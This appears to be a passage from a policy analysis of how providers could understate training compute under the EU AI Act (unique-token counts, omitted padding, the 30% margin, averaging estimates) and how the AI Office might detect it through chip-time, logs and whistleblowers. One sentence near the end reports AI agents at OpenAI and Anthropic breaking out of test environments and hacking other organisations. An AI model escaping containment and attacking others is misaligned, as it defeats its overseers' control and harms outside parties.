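| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
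| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Sound | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

These sizes describe the data after pre-processing and before training, so they don't include repeats or padding. Providers may leave out dynamic datasets, and they don't have to explain how they tokenized text or how often they sampled video. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline".

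The test case's 3 trillion tokens fall in the middle band for text, which spans a factor of 10,000. Even an outsider who knew that the model had 400 billion parameters could only place 6ND between 2.4 × 10^21 and 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That range includes both EU thresholds. The true figure, 2.88 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the range because the developer repeated the data.

Some providers publish more than the template requires. In its summary for Apertus 1.5, the Swiss National AI Institute chose the highest band for text and specified 17 trillion tokens. It also named the tokenizer it used to measure the data and listed its main datasets. Multiplying 17 trillion by the larger model's 70 billion parameters and by 6 gives 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The result agrees with the developers' technical reports, in which that model processed about 17 trillion tokens across both versions.

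An outsider with only the summary couldn't be sure of that result, for two reasons. The summary lists the 17 trillion in its row for text, while the total in the technical reports includes image and sound tokens. The summary also covers an 8-billion-parameter model that had about 4 trillion tokens of new training. If that model also started from 15 trillion, it processed 19 trillion in all, 12% more than the published figure.

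The other reason is that the summary gives no number of epochs. If the larger model had been trained on a dataset of 17 trillion tokens for one and a half epochs, its training compute would be 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's upper threshold.

For images and sound, the institute gave only the bands: 1 million to 1 billion images and 10,000 to 1 million hours. Apertus 1.5 uses an average of about 2,080 tokens per image and 144,000 per hour of sound, so the bands allow for 3.5 billion to 2.2 trillion tokens. The list of datasets narrows this only slightly. One dataset has roughly a billion images, so the institute presumably used only part of it, but the summary doesn't show how much. Training the larger model on 2.2 trillion tokens would take 9.3 × 10^23 FLOP. That is 13% of the figure for the 17 trillion tokens, so the number of epochs would be more useful to an outsider.

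Many developers have published much less. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026), many had provided only sketchy information about their training data, or none.

### Checking the count against chip time

The chip-days on the documentation form are a better check because they don't depend on which tokens the developer counts. The AI Office can divide the reported compute by the number of operations the chips would have performed at peak speed, which gives the utilisation that the reported figure implies.

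The test case takes 20.2 million chip-hours, or about 840,000 H100-days. At peak speed, the chips would perform 7.2 × 10^25 operations in that time. Here is the implied utilisation for several ways of reporting the same run, compared with the 20% to 60% that Erben and colleagues call typical:

| What the developer leaves out | Reported compute | Implied utilisation | Within the typical range? |
|---|---|---|---|
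| Nothing | 2.88 × 10^25 FLOP | 40% | Yes |
| Padding, if it is 10% of positions | 2.59 × 10^25 FLOP | 36% | Yes |
| Images and sound, if the data is like the larger Apertus model's | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 22% | Yes |
| Images and sound, if the data is like InternVL3.5's | 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 11% | No |
| Repeated tokens | 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 10% | No |

The AI Office would probably notice if the developer left out the repeats, but not if it left out the padding. With two epochs of 6 trillion tokens instead of four epochs of 3 trillion, the unique-token figure would imply a utilisation of exactly 20%, at the edge of the range.

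The check is weaker for developers that train more efficiently, because they can leave out a larger share of their tokens before the implied utilisation looks low. At a true utilisation of 40%, a developer could omit half its tokens before the implied utilisation fell below 20%. At 25% it could omit only a fifth, and at 60% it could omit two-thirds. If the test case had run at 60%, it would have taken 13.5 million chip-hours, and a reported figure just under 10^25 FLOP would have implied a utilisation of almost 21%.

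Implied utilisation can be low even if the developer left nothing out. Reflection reported an average of only 18% for its Beam model. A provider with an implied utilisation of 10% might explain that its chips were often idle, or that the chip-days included experiments. The AI Office would need to ask for records to support the explanation.

The check also requires knowing the number format, but the form has no field for it. With 8-bit numbers, which double an H100's peak speed, the run would have taken half the chip time at 40% utilisation. The unique-token figure would still imply 10% of the 8-bit peak. But if the AI Office assumed 16-bit numbers, it would calculate 20% and might not notice anything wrong.

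Rounding can also distort the implied utilisation. The provider may round chip-days to one significant figure, so 149,000 becomes 100,000 and the implied utilisation is almost 50% too high. In the test case, 840,000 rounds to 800,000, which makes it only 5% too high.

Erben and colleagues suggest using energy as another check, since a regulator could infer chip-hours from it. If each H100 and its share of the servers and cooling drew one kilowatt, the test case would use about 20,000 megawatt-hours, however the developer counted its tokens. But the form allows a provider that doesn't know its energy use to estimate it from the computing resources. An estimate calculated from chip-days would only convert the chip-days into another unit.

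### How large a gap is suspicious

In Erben and colleagues' comparison of chip-based and parameter-based estimates, the average gap was a factor of 1.4, plus or minus 0.68. If 0.68 is the standard deviation, a twofold gap is not unusual. The unique-token figure in the test case is too low by a factor of four, which would be almost four standard deviations above the average gap. Leaving out 10% padding changes the estimate by a factor of 1.11, which is less than the average gap, so this kind of comparison could not reliably detect it.

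Erben and colleagues would treat a gap as evidence of non-compliance only if it was implausibly large, such as more than tenfold. By that standard, the unique-token figure would be evidence of non-compliance for the Commission's Model G, which trained for 164 epochs, but not for the test case.

A tenfold tolerance seems too lenient for a provider's own figures. In the test case, a tenfold gap would imply 4% utilisation, which a developer paying for 20 million chip-hours would be unlikely to accept. However, a regulator doesn't need proof of a violation to ask a question, and Erben and colleagues say it could request the inputs to both formulas whenever it wanted to look more closely.

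Comparing estimates can't detect false inputs. If the developer reported a quarter of its chip-days as well as a quarter of its compute, the implied utilisation would be a normal 40%. The developer would then be misstating how long its chips ran, which is harder to defend than a narrow definition of "training tokens". To detect this, the AI Office would need evidence from someone else, such as the cloud company that rented out the chips. Erben and colleagues suggest that providers could voluntarily ask their cloud companies for usage data as proof of compliance.

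### Averaging the two estimates

Erben and colleagues recommend using the harmonic mean as the final figure. For two estimates a and b, this is 2ab ÷ (a + b), so it can never be more than twice the lower estimate.

The choice of average makes little difference when the estimates are close. For 2.59 × 10^25 and 2.88 × 10^25 FLOP, the harmonic mean is only about 0.3% lower than the ordinary average. It matters much more if one of the estimates counts only unique tokens. For the test case's 7.2 × 10^24 and 2.88 × 10^25, the three common averages are:

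| Average | Result |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.80 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Geometric mean | 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Harmonic mean | 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP |

All three figures are above the EU's upper threshold, but a small change to the dataset would put the harmonic mean below it. Suppose the developer trained for five epochs on 2.4 trillion tokens. It would still process 12 trillion tokens, so the chip-based estimate would correctly stay at 2.88 × 10^25 FLOP, almost three times the threshold. Counting only unique tokens would give 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer would report the harmonic mean, 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

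The Commission didn't adopt this recommendation. If a provider makes both estimates anyway, the AI Office would learn more from seeing them separately, because averaging them would hide a fourfold gap that shows something is wrong.

### What the error margin allows

The guidelines allow a 30% margin, so a provider can leave out up to 23% of the true compute (1 − 1 ÷ 1.3) or report up to 43% too much, as long as the estimate is its best judgement. In the test case, any figure from about 2.2 × 10^25 to 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP would be within the margin.

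The margin applies to the whole estimate, so separate omissions add up. If a provider leaves out 10% of positions as padding and then 15% of the rest for some other reason, it has left out 23.5% in total, slightly more than the margin allows.

This matters most for models just above a threshold. Suppose a developer trains the 400-billion-parameter model on 5.3 trillion tokens, which takes 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP. If it counted only 4.1 trillion of those tokens, it would report 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold and within 30% of the true figure.

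The developer's best judgement should be 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP, because its training log shows 5.3 trillion tokens. It could argue that its reported figure complies with the wording because it is accurate to within 30%, but that margin is meant for providers that can't estimate precisely. The argument would also effectively raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25 for any provider that used it, although the AI Act applies the threshold to the compute itself, not to the provider's estimate.

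If a provider leaves a small item such as padding out of its count, the numbers alone look normal. The AI Office's best chance of noticing is probably to read the assumptions that the provider has to document, which works only if the provider wrote down that it subtracted the padding.

### How the Commission has used its powers

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to request information and documents from providers, evaluate their models, require them to correct problems, and fine them, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026).

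If a provider should have notified the Commission and didn't, the Commission can designate its model as one with systemic risk and fine the provider. Under the guidelines, the extra duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition for systemic risk, even if the Commission finds out later. A provider that relied on a count of unique tokens could therefore have been breaking several rules for months.

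Evaluating a model wouldn't reveal how many tokens it had processed, but it might show that the model was capable enough for the Commission to designate it anyway.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, 2026, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked about cybersecurity, access for outside evaluators, monitoring of models after release, and copyright. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request and then fine it for failing to respond.

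Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes that the AI Office expected providers to have already checked whether their models met the criteria for systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. A provider that had wrongly put its model below the threshold might not have received those questions.

The Commission sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, after AI agents at both companies broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. It was still assessing the replies in early December and could open formal investigations that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

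There is no public sign that the Commission has challenged any provider's compute figure. One likely reason is that the companies it has been most concerned about have little to gain from a low count, since their largest models are far above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Developers close to the threshold have more to gain but attract less attention.

The number of models could make checking difficult. Erben and colleagues projected how many would exceed 10^25 FLOP by various dates up to August 2026. Their projections ranged from 25 to 2,007, and they warned that the authorities might not have enough staff to deal with hundreds of models.

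The AI Office has some help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a secure tool for whistleblowers, both described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The tool could be particularly useful for token counts, because any engineer who worked on the training run would probably know whether it repeated the data.

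Once the AI Office suspected an undercount, it could quickly check whether the developer had counted repeats by asking for the training log, because the number of steps and the size of each batch give D. To find out how many positions were padding, it would also need the records or code that show how the developer filled each batch.
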